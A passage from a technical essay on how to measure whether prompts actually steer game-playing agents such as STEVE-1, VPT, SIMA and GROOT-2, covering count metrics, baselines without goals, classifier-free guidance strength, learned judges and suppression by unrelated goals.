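The raw count is a better default than a success rate for anything an agent can do many times in an episode, because a success rate depends on the chosen threshold. A threshold of one log or of fifteen shows no steering, while a threshold of seven makes the steering look perfect. Success within a time limit makes more sense for things the agent does once, such as building a tower.

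The time limit is also a threshold. The SIMA Team gave their agents as little as three seconds for some tasks, and experienced human players often ran out of time, so the team report human results both with and without the limits.

Time to first success can reveal an effect that a low threshold hides. If the agent above takes 90 seconds to get its first log without a prompt and 20 seconds with one, the prompt made it turn to trees sooner. But this score ignores everything after the first log, and it needs a rule for episodes in which the agent never succeeds. Leaving those episodes out makes a poor agent look good, since one that gets a log in ten seconds once and fails nine times would average ten seconds. Plotting the share of episodes that have succeeded by each moment is safer because it includes the failures.

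The rule for counting failures can be hard to work out from published results. *Game-TARS* (2025), which describes a ByteDance agent of the same name, gives the average number of steps that agents took on Minecraft tasks, with starting points chosen so that each task was possible within 600 steps. VPT succeeded in 6.0% of episodes on tasks outside menus and combat. If the testers had counted each failure as 600 steps, its average would have been at least 564, but the paper gives 377. They must have used a shorter limit or treated failures in some other way, and the step counts are hard to interpret without knowing which.

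Success can also require the agent to stop. In the SIMA 2 tests, the text that signals success often has to stay on the screen for several seconds, and some tasks limit how many actions the agent may take after finishing. So an agent that opens a menu by accident and then closes it does not pass. A rule like this might have changed the STEVE-1 result in which the agent opened its inventory in all ten episodes that asked it to look at the sky.

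### Choosing before the runs

Three ways to count logs and three ways to turn the count into a score already make nine versions of the log metric. If someone chooses among them after seeing the results, one may well show a difference by luck. The tester should therefore write down the metric, and which way it should move, before running anything. For example:

- The metric is the number of logs picked up in 3,000 frames, from the same starting states for every prompt, all with trees in view.
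- It should be higher under "chop a tree" than with no goal.
- It should be lower under "collect seeds" than with no goal.
- "Collect seeds" will probably raise distance and dirt as side effects.

The direction is not always obvious, which is another reason to write it down. A prompt to make planks should raise the number of logs picked up and may lower the number left at the end. In their plots, Lifshitz and colleagues bolded the prompts they expected to stand out. This makes their expectations clear, but a plan dated before the runs would be stronger evidence that the results did not influence which prompts they chose.

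### Reading the score from the game

The most reliable source for a count is the game's own state, because the game already stores how many logs the agent has. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built *GameWorld*, a benchmark of 170 tasks in 34 browser games, on this principle. They added code to each game that gives the scoring program access to variables such as score, coordinates, lives and coins, with 233 variables across the benchmark. The same game state always produces the same score. They argue that reading text from the screen, checking pixels and asking a model to judge all add noise.

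Each task in *GameWorld* has a starting value and a target value for some quantity. The scoring program computes whether the agent reached the target, and its progress as a fraction of the way there:

progress = (best value reached − starting value) / (target value − starting value),

on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent loses all its lives, the game restarts and the agent carries on with whatever remains of its step budget, keeping its best progress so far. One early mistake therefore does not ruin a run. But an agent that dies quickly gets more attempts, and the score reflects its best one. Like the most logs held at once, this is a maximum, and it is a poor guide to what the agent typically does.

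Game state has two limits. Someone has to choose the variables for each game by hand, and most commercial games don't expose them. The SIMA Team therefore combine three sources:

| Source of the score | Where they use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Game state | Three research environments and Minecraft | Needs access to the game's internals |
| On-screen text, pixel colours and the agent's own key presses | Eight commercial games | Only covers outcomes that these reveal |
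| Human raters watching videos | Six of the same commercial games | Slow and expensive |

Software reads the text in pop-ups and menus, so a message that the player has obtained an item can serve as a sign of success. When a task has no such sign, five people independently judge each video, since raters do not always agree.

### Learned judges

A model trained to match videos with text could in principle score any task without task-specific code. The STEVE-1 developers used MineCLIP this way for their eleven visual prompts. For two of the goals, it ranked the wrong episodes closest. These two goals only partly matched the three exceptions the developers found by watching the videos.

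Zheng and colleagues tested MineCLIP more thoroughly. They asked 20 expert players which of two videos showed a better attempt at the same task, and kept the 236 pairs with a clear winner. They measured how well automatic judges predicted the players' choices using the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 100. GPT-4o wrote criteria for the task, then scored every 30th frame against them.

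| Type of task | MineCLIP | GPT-4o with criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 73 | 73 |
| Building | 45 | 85 |
| Crafting | 44 | 62 |
| Survival | 11 | 100 |
| Exploring | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 34.6 | 84.0 |

MineCLIP judged mining as well as GPT-4o did but was useless for judging exploration. This makes sense if it mostly recognises what is in view, since a player hitting a block looks distinctive in a one-second clip, while exploration takes place over minutes. The paper's headline figure of 91.5% agreement for GPT-4o is an average over six qualities, including creativity and efficiency. Agreement on task progress, the quality closest to what a steering test needs, is 84%. All of these scores exclude pairs that the players considered ties or equally bad, which are the hardest to judge.

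Newer models still make many mistakes when they have little visual evidence. Tang and colleagues showed models a few frames covering less than a second and asked whether an agent had just completed its task. GPT-5.5 was right 78.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86.3% for a small model they had trained for the purpose. GPT-5.5 judged 20.1% of unfinished tasks complete and 23.9% of completed tasks unfinished.

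Errors like these shrink the apparent effect of a prompt. Let *s* be the true success rate, *f* the share of failures that the judge accepts and *r* the share of successes that it rejects. The success rate it reports is *s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*f*. Subtracting the figure for one prompt from the figure for another gives

reported gap = (1 − *f* − *r*) × true gap,

as long as the judge makes the same errors under both prompts. With GPT-5.5's error rates, the multiplier is 0.56, so a true gap of 50 percentage points would look like 28. A judge that watched the whole episode would probably do better.

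The larger danger is that a judge's errors depend on the prompt. Someone who knows the agent was told to chop wood may be more likely to see wood-chopping. Raters and models should therefore answer the same question about every video, such as "did the agent cut down a tree?", without knowing which prompt the agent was given.

### Do scripted tests agree with people?

A count can be accurate and still miss what people care about. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) tested this in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, using agents in the Playhouse, a simulated house full of furniture and toys. Their standard was live evaluation, in which people gave an agent instructions in real time and judged the results. Each agent was evaluated over about 2,200 five-minute episodes. The team compared this standard with scripted probe tasks, which pair a fixed instruction with code that detects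 success.

The two methods ranked the agents in only roughly the same order, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 means identical rankings. The scripted tests identified bad agents well enough but were too noisy to trust above a certain level of competence.

The Interactive Agents Team describe several problems with scripted tasks. Code needs exact thresholds, so someone has to decide how high an agent must raise an object for it to count as lifted, and whether that height depends on the object. Scripted tasks also cover few of the things people ask for, and developers can build an agent that does well on a particular probe but can do little else. The live scores are flawed too, because people tended to give less competent agents easier instructions, which makes the difference between good and bad agents look smaller.

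The team instead replayed a recording of two people playing, stopped it when one gave an instruction, and let the agent take over. Human raters then marked the agent's response as a success or failure. With 160 scenarios and ten attempts at each, the correlation with live evaluation rose to 0.81, and the method took less than a sixth of the human time.

Later evidence is more encouraging but less direct. SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate on both human-scored and automatically scored tasks, but the tasks in the two sets were different, and agents with such different success rates are easy to rank. Zheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between GPT-4o's ratings of task progress and people's ratings of the same videos, close to the 0.83 between two people's ratings. This supports model judges more than scripted counts, and the people were watching recordings instead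 of giving the agent instructions.

The DeepMind result is a good reason not to treat a log count as a measure of how useful an agent is, but a weaker reason not to use one in a steering test. The correlations compare different agents on general helpfulness, whereas a steering test compares the same agent under different prompts and measures only whether it cuts more wood.

### What success rates leave out

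Recent Minecraft evaluations mostly report success rates. *Game-TARS* reports results on more than 800 MCU tasks, each with its own instruction, a hand-picked starting point and at least three attempts. One version of the agent succeeded on 72.0% of tasks involving movement and objects, 55.4% of tasks in menus and 66.1% of combat tasks. Tang and colleagues report that HiSTEVE succeeded 85.0% of the time on MineStudio Bench (20 tasks, three attempts each) and 37.4% of the time on OpenHA.

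These are large improvements in competence, but a success rate covers only the episodes in which the instruction matches the task. It is M(*g*) with success as the metric, and it leaves out M(0) and how often the agent does the same task under other instructions.

Success rates can miss large differences in how agents respond to prompts. In the comparison by Tang and colleagues, two older agents, VPT and STEVE-1, have identical results on MineStudio Bench: 20.0% for mining, 13.3% for killing animals and monsters, 0% for crafting and 6.7% for smelting, or six successes in 60 attempts for each agent. On OpenHA, VPT is slightly ahead, with 4.8% against 4.4%. Yet VPT takes no instructions, while STEVE-1 collects many times more dirt or seeds than VPT when given the right prompt. The success rates miss this difference because most of the tasks are too hard for either agent.

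An agent can even score high without instructions. Zheng and colleagues included a version of VPT that OpenAI had trained further to obtain diamonds, which requires a crafting table early on. At making a crafting table from scratch, this version scored 0.90 and STEVE-1 scored 0.45, although only STEVE-1 had been told what to make. The Interactive Agents Team found something similar with an agent that could not see. It answered questions about the house reasonably well, presumably by guessing common answers, but failed almost completely at following instructions to move things.

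Game-TARS probably uses its instructions to reach 72.0%, since the tasks are varied and VPT's default play succeeds on only 6.0% of them. But each task has its own starting point, which may hint at what to do, and a more skilled agent could use such hints better than VPT can. The main results for Game-TARS and HiSTEVE don't include runs with the instruction removed. Testers could add these, along with runs under another task's instruction, using the same starting points and scoring code.

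## What should the goal-conditioned agent be compared with?

For a run "without a goal", the tester can blank out the agent's goal input, use a different agent that never had one, or write a prompt with no particular goal. Each choice gives a different M(0), and so a different estimate of the goal prompt's effect.

| Baseline | What its gap from M(chop) contains | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A separate pretrained agent | The goal's effect, plus every other difference between the two agents | Nothing separates the two |
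| The same network with its goal removed | The effect of having this goal | The network needs practice at acting without a goal |
| An agent trained without goals | The goal's effect during play, plus whatever goals contributed to learning | Requires another training run |
| A neutral prompt | The effect of the prompt's content | No prompt is completely neutral |
| The average over all goals | How far this goal stands out from the others | Depends on which goals are in the set |
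| Random actions | Everything the agent has learned | Almost any trained agent does better |

### STEVE-1's separate baseline

STEVE-1's unconditional agent was the early-game version of VPT, which is a different network. The gap between the two agents has two parts:

M<sub>STEVE</sub>(chop) − M<sub>VPT</sub> = [M<sub>STEVE</sub>(chop) − M<sub>STEVE</sub>(0)] + [M<sub>STEVE</sub>(0) − M<sub>VPT</sub>].

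The goal accounts only for M<sub>STEVE</sub>(chop) − M<sub>STEVE</sub>(0). The rest is the difference between the two agents' default behaviour, which would exist even if STEVE-1 ignored every prompt.

Some of that difference comes from STEVE-1's extra training, which lasted 160 million frames, or almost three passes through its dataset. Two of the three sets of human recordings in that dataset show people building houses. Builders need blocks, and dirt is the easiest block to get, so this training alone may have made STEVE-1 dig more.

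The rest depends on which VPT model STEVE-1 started from, because the models behave differently. The foundation model imitates the whole collection of internet videos. The early-game model was trained further on the first few minutes of play, when people reliably make crafting tables and simple tools. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), OpenAI's researchers thought this made it more likely to gather resources and make tools. Another model was further trained with reinforcement learning, with a diamond pickaxe as the final aim. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) puts that training at over 230,000 hours of game time and describes the resulting behaviour as very consistent. According to *GROOT* (2023), which describes another Minecraft agent, this model first looks for trees wherever it starts.

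It is unclear which of these became STEVE-1. The list of training settings in *STEVE-1* gives the size of the VPT network but not the starting weights. Later papers disagree, with *MineDreamer* naming the reinforcement-learning version and *GROOT* the early-game version. STEVE-1's developers trained copies from several starting points for 100 million frames each and found that the reinforcement-learning version generally gave the best results. This makes it the more likely starting point for the main agent but doesn't prove that it was used.

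If STEVE-1 started from the early-game model, the baseline is STEVE-1 before its goal training. If it started from the reinforcement-learning version, the gap between STEVE-1 and the baseline also includes the difference between a tree-seeking agent and one that plays a more varied early game. This matters most for wood, because *MineDreamer* reports that the reinforcement-learning version collects more of it than the other two in a suitable biome. But the *MineDreamer* rerun used that version as its unconditional agent, and STEVE-1 still collected about five times as much wood. A tree-seeking start is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although the rerun also changed the biomes.

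An agent's starting policy can make a very large difference to its scores. *CrafterDojo* (2025) repeats the STEVE-1 recipe in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. It compares four copies of the agent that differed only in their starting policy. All four had the same goal training and the same planner, which broke long tasks into short goals. The copy that started from random weights made an iron pickaxe in 1% of episodes. The others made one in 11%, 28% and 44% of episodes, depending on what kind of play their starting policy had learned from. All four received goals in the same way, so a tester would learn very little about steering by comparing the best copy with the worst.

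A separate baseline can also produce results that look absurd. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GROOT-2*, tested several agents on 100 Minecraft tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Their results include the VPT foundation model, which had no prompt, and STEVE-1 with text prompts:

| Type of task | VPT, no prompt | STEVE-1, text prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ride | 7% | 54% |
| Interact | 21% | 53% |
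| Plant | 22% | 33% |
| Breed | 2% | 4% |
| Combat | 11% | 12% |
| Craft | 4% | 5% |
| Mine | 7% | 6% |
| Hunt | 20% | 9% |

When told to hunt, STEVE-1 hunts half as much as the foundation model. This is more likely because its extra training, on house-building and diamond-seeking, made it worse at hunting than because the prompt discourages hunting. The prompt may still help, but testing that requires measuring how often STEVE-1 itself hunts without one.

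### The same network without its goal

STEVE-1 can supply that baseline without further training. To make classifier-free guidance possible, its developers removed the goal vector at random 10% of the time during goal training, so the network also learned to predict a player's next action from the screen alone.

With guidance, the program runs the network twice for every frame, once with the goal and once without. Each run gives every available action a score, or logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The program then combines the two sets of scores:

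logits = (1 + λ) · conditional − λ · unconditional.

The guidance strength λ is a number the tester chooses. Rearranging the formula makes its role clearer:

logits = unconditional + (1 + λ) · (conditional − unconditional).

The agent starts from what it would do with no goal, then adds the goal's effect multiplied by 1 + λ. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary conditioning on the goal, and λ = −1 gives the same network acting without a goal. The steerability test in *STEVE-1* used λ = 6 for text prompts and λ = 7 for clips, so it multiplied the goal's effect by seven for text and eight for clips.

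In terms of probabilities, guidance multiplies the no-goal probability of each action by a power of the ratio between the two runs, then rescales so that the total is one:

π<sub>λ</sub>(*a*) ∝ π(*a* | no goal) × [π(*a* | goal) / π(*a* | no goal)]<sup>1+λ</sup>.

For example, suppose an agent standing near a tree can either hit it or walk on. The network gives hitting the tree a probability of 20% with no goal, 30% under "chop a tree" and 15% under "collect seeds". Guidance turns these modest differences into large ones:

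| λ | Hits the tree under "chop a tree" | Hits the tree under "collect seeds" |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 20% | 20% |
| 0 | 30% | 15% |
| 3 | 68% | 6% |
| 6 | 92% | 2% |

If the goal does not change the network's output, the two runs agree and guidance produces the same behaviour at every λ. But guidance exaggerates every difference between the runs, including a general increase in activity when any goal is present, so a comparison with an unrelated goal is still necessary.

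Running STEVE-1 at λ = −1 in the same ten worlds would have given a matched M(0) from the same weights.

This baseline is fair only because the network sometimes practised without a goal. A network that always had a goal in training may behave strangely when the input is blank, and the gap would then partly reflect that behaviour. Practising without goals seems to do little harm to performance. STEVE-1's developers also trained a version that always had a goal, and at λ = 0 that version was slightly better on a few metrics. With guidance at λ = 3, which only the version with goal-free practice can use, that version collected two to three times as many items as the one that always had a goal. Both travelled about the same distance.

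### How much the result depends on λ

Lifshitz and colleagues also varied λ while keeping the trained network fixed. Log and dirt collection peaked at a λ of about 5 to 7 and then declined. With tuned guidance, the agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt, 15 times as much wood and 23 times as many seeds as it did at λ = 0, and travelled 1.7 times as far.

These gains are as large as some of STEVE-1's headline gains over VPT. Dividing one by the other gives a rough idea of how STEVE-1 would have compared with VPT if nobody had used guidance:

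| Metric | STEVE-1 relative to VPT, as published | Gain from guidance | Implied STEVE-1 relative to VPT at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 75 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Wood | 4.9 | 15 | 0.3 |
| Seeds | 22 | 23 | 1.0 |
| Distance | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The last column combines two experiments, so it is only approximate. Even so, a tester who ran the same network with λ = 0 might well have found that "chop a tree" produced less wood than VPT collects with no prompt, and that "collect seeds" made no difference.

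The wood figures also suggest that VPT is a misleading baseline and that, unexpectedly, comparing against it understates the prompt's effect. If the wood prompt helps even slightly at λ = 0, STEVE-1 collects no more wood without a goal than it does with the prompt at λ = 0, which is a fifteenth of what it collects with guidance. The prompt with guidance would then raise wood collection at least 15-fold over STEVE-1's own default, compared with the published 4.9-fold increase over VPT. STEVE-1 probably chops less wood by default than VPT does. For dirt, the same argument gives a minimum increase of 7.5-fold, far below the published 75-fold, so the published figure could be about right or a large overestimate.

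Testers should therefore report λ with any steerability result and explain how they chose it. A tester who tries ten values and reports the best result from those same episodes will overstate the effect. If two agents are tested at different values of λ, the difference in their scores may come only from that setting. Reporting the target metric at λ = −1, λ = 0 and the chosen λ would show how much of the steering the network learned and how much comes from exaggeration.

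*STEVE-1* does not explain the decline at high λ, but the formula suggests that it happens because strong guidance favours actions that are distinctive of a goal over actions that achieve it. Suppose a useful action has a probability of 50% without the goal and 80% with it, while an odd action has a probability of 0.01% without the goal and 0.1% with it. The odd action is almost never right, but the goal makes it ten times as likely, compared with 1.6 times for the useful one. At λ = 6, guidance raises both ratios to the seventh power, and the agent takes the odd action about 99% of the time.

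### An agent that never had instructions

In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) trained Google DeepMind's first SIMA agent to imitate people following written instructions in commercial games and research environments. They also trained a version that received no language input in training or testing, to find out how much of SIMA's success an agent could achieve through generally sensible behaviour, such as picking up whatever is nearby.

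The two agents differed only in whether they had language, so they were much more alike than STEVE-1 and VPT. Even so, the difference in their performance reflects more than the use of instructions during play. An agent that trains with instructions may learn to see or move better, because the words help it make sense of the recordings, and it would keep some of that skill if a tester later removed the instruction. SIMA uses the same guidance formula as STEVE-1, so its network can also act without language. Running it that way would have provided a matched baseline as well.

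Unlike a matched baseline, the agent without language had every opportunity to learn the tasks from the screen alone, so its score shows how far the tasks need language. In one of the team's examples, the agent finds a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, and can guess what to do without an instruction. If a test consisted of scenes like this, the agent without language would do about as well as SIMA, and SIMA's high score would not show whether it uses instructions. Something close to this happened in the robot study described earlier, where hiding the instructions made little difference.

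Abi Raad and colleagues therefore designed the tests so that guessing would fail:

- The starting scene allows many different actions, and ideally the testers try several instructions from the same scene.
- Many tasks in the research environments include distractor objects. Touching one counts as an immediate failure, even if the agent goes on to do what it was told.
- In some tests, a new instruction interrupts the agent partway through the old one, and the agent has to switch.
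- Human judges, who score videos from the commercial games, fail an agent that does something irrelevant before completing the task.

The rule about distractors makes a big difference to the score of an agent that ignores its instruction. In a room with five objects and the instruction "lift the green cube", an agent that lifts everything it can reach will eventually lift the cube, so it scores 100% without the rule. With the rule, it succeeds only if it lifts the cube first, which happens 20% of the time if it picks at random.

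SIMA did far better than the agent without language. The team compared the two with permutation tests, shuffling the scores between the agents many times and counting how often chance alone produced a difference as large as the real one. In every environment, this happened less than one time in a thousand. The team concluded that SIMA uses language and that sensible behaviour alone cannot solve their tasks. Another comparison supports the second conclusion. For each environment, the team trained an agent on all the others, and it too almost always beat the agent without language.

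On one set of tasks in the space-exploration game *No Man's Sky*, SIMA succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 11% for the agent without language and 60% for experienced human players. Some of the humans failed because the judging was strict. For example, they opened the starship menu before recharging a mining tool as instructed. Since an agent can reach 11% without being told anything, only 23 of SIMA's 34 percentage points need an explanation involving language.

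The team trained SIMA with three different seeds but trained the baseline, an agent without language, only once, so an unlucky run could have made the baseline worse than usual. The gaps are so large that this is unlikely to change the conclusion.

They also tested SIMA with guidance switched off (λ = 0) in three research environments. It did noticeably worse than with guidance, but still significantly better than the agent without language. Unlike the STEVE-1 results, this is reassuring, because it shows that SIMA had learned to use its instructions even without guidance to exaggerate their effect.

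### Neutral prompts, averages and random actions

Some agents have no version without a goal. A large language model that plays a game always receives some text, and an empty instruction may disrupt its play. The tester can instead use a neutral prompt such as "play the game", as tests of the Motif method in *NetHack* did. Like an unrelated goal, a neutral prompt shows whether the agent simply performs better with any prompt.

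A neutral prompt such as "play the game" is still an instruction. A network trained on human play may well respond to it by gathering wood, since most games of Minecraft begin that way. In STEVE-1, the prior would turn the prompt into the vector for a particular kind of clip, and every clip shows the player doing something specific. Using several neutral prompts is safer than using one. If the log count varies a lot between them, none of them is a good M(0).

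Using the average over all the goals in the test as the baseline avoids having to find a neutral prompt. The average should leave out the target goal, because including it pulls the baseline towards the result. With *K* goals, including it shrinks the gap to (*K* − 1)/*K* of its true size, so a test with two goals would show half the gap. STEVE-1's developers left it out when they plotted the relevant prompt against the irrelevant ones during training.

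The average also depends on which goals the tester includes. If ten other goals each yield one log, the baseline is one. If the tester replaces five of them with goals such as "break leaves" that each yield eight logs as a by-product, the baseline rises to 4.5, although the agent hasn't changed.

A network that practised without goals has already computed an average of a similar kind. With no goal to go on, the best prediction of the next action is

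π(*a* | *o*) = Σ<sub>g</sub> *P*(*g* | *o*) π(*a* | *o*, *g*),

where *P*(*g* | *o*) is how often each goal goes with that view in the training data. This baseline gives more weight to common goals and to goals that suit the scene, so near a tree it leans towards chopping. The tester's average gives every goal in the test the same weight everywhere. M(chop) can therefore exceed one baseline by a lot and the other by very little, and both results can be correct.

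Random actions are the weakest baseline. Getting a log takes about 60 frames of uninterrupted hitting. If an agent hits with a probability of one half at each frame, its chance of hitting 60 times in a row is less than one in a billion billion. Any agent that has learned to chop wood will beat this baseline, whatever its prompt. Random actions are still a useful check on the metric, because the metric is too easy if they score well.

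### How training produces an agent that ignores its goal

The choice of baseline matters most when an agent has learned to ignore its goal completely, and Cai and colleagues explain one way this can happen. GROOT-2 and its predecessor GROOT learn their own goal vectors from recordings of play. An encoder turns a whole recording into a vector *z*. The policy then has to reproduce the player's actions, using *z* and the frames up to that point. Training on unlabelled recordings minimises the sum of two terms:

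loss = BC + KL.

BC (behaviour cloning) measures how badly the policy predicts the player's actions. KL measures how much *z* depends on the rest of the recording, beyond what the encoder could infer from the first frame. Without the KL term, *z* could just encode the player's key presses.

Very different agents can have a similar loss. As an invented example, suppose a policy that predicts actions from the screen alone has BC = 10 and KL = 0. Another policy uses *z* to learn what the player is trying to do, which lowers BC to 6 but raises KL to 4. Both have a loss of 10. In general, information in *z* can lower BC by roughly as much as it raises KL, but no more. Using *z* therefore does little to reduce the loss of a policy that already predicts well from the screen.

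Cai and colleagues place agents on a scale according to the ratio

R = BC / (BC + KL).

At R = 1, *z* has no influence on the policy, which is known as posterior collapse. At R = 0, *z* dictates every action and the policy ignores the screen, which the paper calls mechanical imitation. Its example is a clip of someone digging for diamonds. An agent that copies the movements in a different cave walks into lava. A useful agent falls between these extremes, where *z* represents the task and the policy works out the movements from the screen.

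A collapsed agent can look steerable if the tester compares it with the wrong baseline. Suppose its training data contains a lot of house-building, so it digs up plenty of dirt whatever its prompt. Under "get dirt" it would collect far more dirt than an early-game VPT model, but the whole gap would be M<sub>agent</sub>(0) − M<sub>VPT</sub>. The tester could detect the problem by running the same network with no goal or with an unrelated prompt, because the dirt count would be the same in all three cases.

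Mechanical imitation is harder to detect by testing whether behaviour changes with the clip, because an agent that copies each clip also changes its behaviour. Copying fails when the agent is scored on an outcome, such as diamonds collected, in a world that differs from the one in the clip.

GROOT-2 adds labels to some of the training data to try to avoid both extremes. About 35% of the Minecraft recordings had labels. For these, the written label also produces a *z*, and the policy has to reproduce the player's actions from it. Training also pushes the encoder to give the recording a similar *z* to its label, so that the vector represents what a person would say the player was doing. On hunting tasks, success with video prompts rose from 28% for GROOT to 48% for GROOT-2. GROOT tended to repeat the attack action mechanically, while GROOT-2 followed the animals around.

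That is good evidence of a more capable agent, but VPT's 20% is the only one of those results that comes from a run without a goal. GROOT-2 could provide its own baseline. During training, its encoder also learns to produce a *z* from the first frame alone, as a prediction of what the player will do. An agent that acts on this prediction has the same network and skills as the prompted agent, and differs only in not being given a goal.

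## What does it show if unrelated goals reduce the targeted behaviour?

Runs with unrelated goals test whether an agent collects more logs than it does with no goal simply because it is more active. If "collect seeds", "go explore" and "look at the sky" all raise the log count too, the agent has become more active, and only the amount by which "chop a tree" beats the other goals can count as steering. If the unrelated goals leave the log count at its no-goal level or lower it, general activity cannot explain the rise under "chop a tree".

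A drop below the default is more striking because it looks as though the agent has given up a habit to follow its prompt. *STEVE-1* treats the lower log count under "break a flower" as evidence of this. But the count could also fall because another activity took up the time, or because an odd prompt made the agent play worse in general. For some metrics, the default is so low that a drop would be hard to detect.

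### Reading a table of goals and metrics

It helps to put every result in one table, with a row for each goal, a column for each metric, and an extra row for runs with no goal. The numbers here are invented averages for a 2.5-minute episode:

| Prompt | Logs | Seeds | Distance (blocks) | Seconds looking up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 80 | 5 |
| "chop a tree" | 10 | 1 | 40 | 15 |
| "collect seeds" | 1 | 8 | 100 | 5 |
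| "look at the sky" | 1 | 0 | 20 | 90 |
| Nonsense words | 1 | 0 | 20 | 5 |

Each column shows which prompts change a metric, and each row shows what else a prompt changed. Most numbers are not higher than those in the top row, so the prompts don't merely make this agent more active. The rise from 4 logs to 10 under "chop a tree" must therefore have something to do with the prompt's content.

The log count falls from 4 to 1 in three of the rows, and the other measurements in each row suggest why. Under "collect seeds", the agent gathers four times as many seeds and travels farther, so it is playing normally but doing a different task. Under the nonsense prompt, no measurement rises and most fall, as if the agent were stuck or confused.

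"Look at the sky" is harder to interpret, because it lowers the log count by exactly as much as nonsense does. The drop splits into two parts:

M(0) − M(sky) = [M(0) − M(nonsense)] + [M(nonsense) − M(sky)],

which here is 3 = 3 + 0. The first bracket is what the agent loses under a prompt with no useful content, and the second is what the sky prompt's meaning takes away on top of that. If the nonsense prompt had left the log count at 4, the split would have been 0 + 3, and the whole drop would have come from the meaning.

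The last column is evidence that the agent follows "look at the sky", since it looks up for 90 seconds under this prompt, compared with 5 under nonsense and 5 with no goal. An agent that looks up for that long will miss most of the trees, which alone might explain the three lost logs. The log column can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the prompt confuses the agent.

"Chop a tree" clearly raises the log count, by 6 over no goal and by 9 over nonsense. Reporting 9 would mean assuming that any prompt lowers the count by three logs before its meaning has any effect. That may not be true of a familiar prompt, so 6 is the safer figure to report.

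### Less time for wood

Episodes have a fixed length, so an agent that spends time collecting seeds has less time to collect wood. Suppose the agent collects 4 logs per episode by default, and the prompt "collect seeds" makes it spend three-quarters of the episode on seeds. If it plays as usual for the remaining quarter, it will collect 1 log. Its log count falls by 75% even though it treats trees the same way as before.

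This is still steering, since the prompt determined how the agent spent its time. But the drop in logs then results from the rise in seeds, so a tester who presents them as separate evidence is counting the same effect twice. To show that the agent passes up wood it would normally take, the tester has to check what it does when a tree is within reach.

*STEVE-1* reports an extreme case in its matrix of success rates. When the developers prompted the agent with a clip of a player opening the inventory, nine of the ten other behaviours did not occur in any of the ten episodes. The tenth, looking at the sky, occurred in five. A Minecraft player can't walk or hit blocks while the inventory is open, so an agent that leaves it open can do almost nothing else. The agent broke no wood in these episodes as a side effect of opening the menu.

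The clip for exploring is a somewhat better test, because a moving agent usually passes trees and could stop to chop one. The agent broke no wood in any of those ten episodes either, but it swam at some point in nine of them, so it may have had fewer chances to chop trees than expected.

### Prompts that spoil the agent's play

A prompt can also lower a count by putting the network in a situation that was rare in training. Something like this happened by accident with STEVE-1, when clips of a player hitting a block without breaking it made the agent avoid breaking blocks. With such a clip as an unrelated goal, the agent would probably have collected less wood, dirt and seeds because of a detail in less than a second of video.

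The MineDreamer experiments offer a more direct example. When random noise replaced its drawings but the instruction was still "Chop a tree", the agent averaged 2.7 logs. The published ratios imply an average of about 3.5 for the unconditional agent, so the agent with the corrupted goal collected slightly less wood than one with no goal. This is only suggestive, because the two averages are fairly close and come from different networks.

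Under "Collect dirt", however, the noisy version still dug up almost seven times as much dirt as the unconditional agent. A tester therefore can't rule out disruption just because one count went up.

Classifier-free guidance probably makes disruption worse, because it amplifies meaningless differences as well as meaningful ones. If an odd goal vector makes the agent slightly more likely to spin on the spot, guidance strengthens that tendency. Repeating the unrelated-goal runs without guidance (λ = 0) would show how much of any drop in the targeted behaviour comes from guidance.

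The paper's example of a drop is doubtful for a related reason. With the clip for "break a flower", the agent broke a flower in only two of ten episodes but swam in seven, away from any trees. The low log count may therefore be due more to where the agent ended up than to any effort to find flowers. The digging clip is a better comparison because the agent dug in all ten episodes and broke wood in none. Before using an unrelated goal, a tester should check that prompting for it increases the behaviour it names.

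### No room to fall

A count cannot go below zero, so an unrelated goal can lower it noticeably only if the default count is well above zero. STEVE-1's default dirt count is too low for a noticeable drop.

If the 75-fold gain refers to the longest dirt prompt, the unconditional agent averaged about 0.36 dirt blocks per episode, as calculated earlier, or about 39 blocks across its 110 episodes. STEVE-1 averaged more, 0.7 blocks per episode, with the unrelated goal "break a flower", which is the opposite of what the paper reports for logs. If the gain refers instead to the plain prompt "get dirt", the unconditional agent averaged only 0.12 blocks and the difference is larger.

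Neither figure is strong evidence against the log result. Even a prompt that stopped the agent from digging altogether could have lowered the average for dirt by only 0.36 blocks. The 95% interval for "break a flower" extends 0.9 blocks either side of its average, so the experiment had almost no chance of detecting a drop.

The paper's plots are consistent with this calculation but too coarse to confirm it. The dirt axis for text prompts runs to 30 blocks, so a default of 0.36 would sit about 1% of the way up. The axis for clips runs to 70. If the multiple of 75 had come from a clip that averaged 70 blocks, the default would have been about 0.93, above the flower prompt's average. The paper attributes the multiple to text, so the lower figures are more likely. But 0.36 is best treated as a rough estimate, because the paper's numbers aren't fully consistent. It says that longer prompts doubled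 the amount of dirt, whereas 26.7 is 2.9 times 9.2.

The same plots give a rough upper limit on the other defaults. No average for a text prompt can be much higher than the top of its axis, so dividing the top of the axis by the published multiple gives about the highest default possible:

| Metric | Top of the axis for text prompts | STEVE-1 relative to the unconditional agent | Highest likely default |
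|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | 12 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Seeds | 15 | 22 | 0.7 |
| Dirt | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Distance | 300 blocks | 4.3 | 70 blocks |

Distance could have fallen a lot and logs somewhat, but seeds and dirt could hardly have fallen at all. An experiment like this can therefore test for suppression on at most two of its four metrics. The paper's example of a drop, which concerns logs, is consistent with this.

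A tester can make room for a measurable drop by running longer episodes or by starting the agent where the target is easier to get. With longer episodes alone, the unconditional agent would need about 28 minutes to average 4 blocks of dirt, assuming that it kept digging at 0.36 blocks per 2.5 minutes. If the tester makes neither change, the report should say that the column contains no information about suppression, rather than that the agent showed none.

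### Controls

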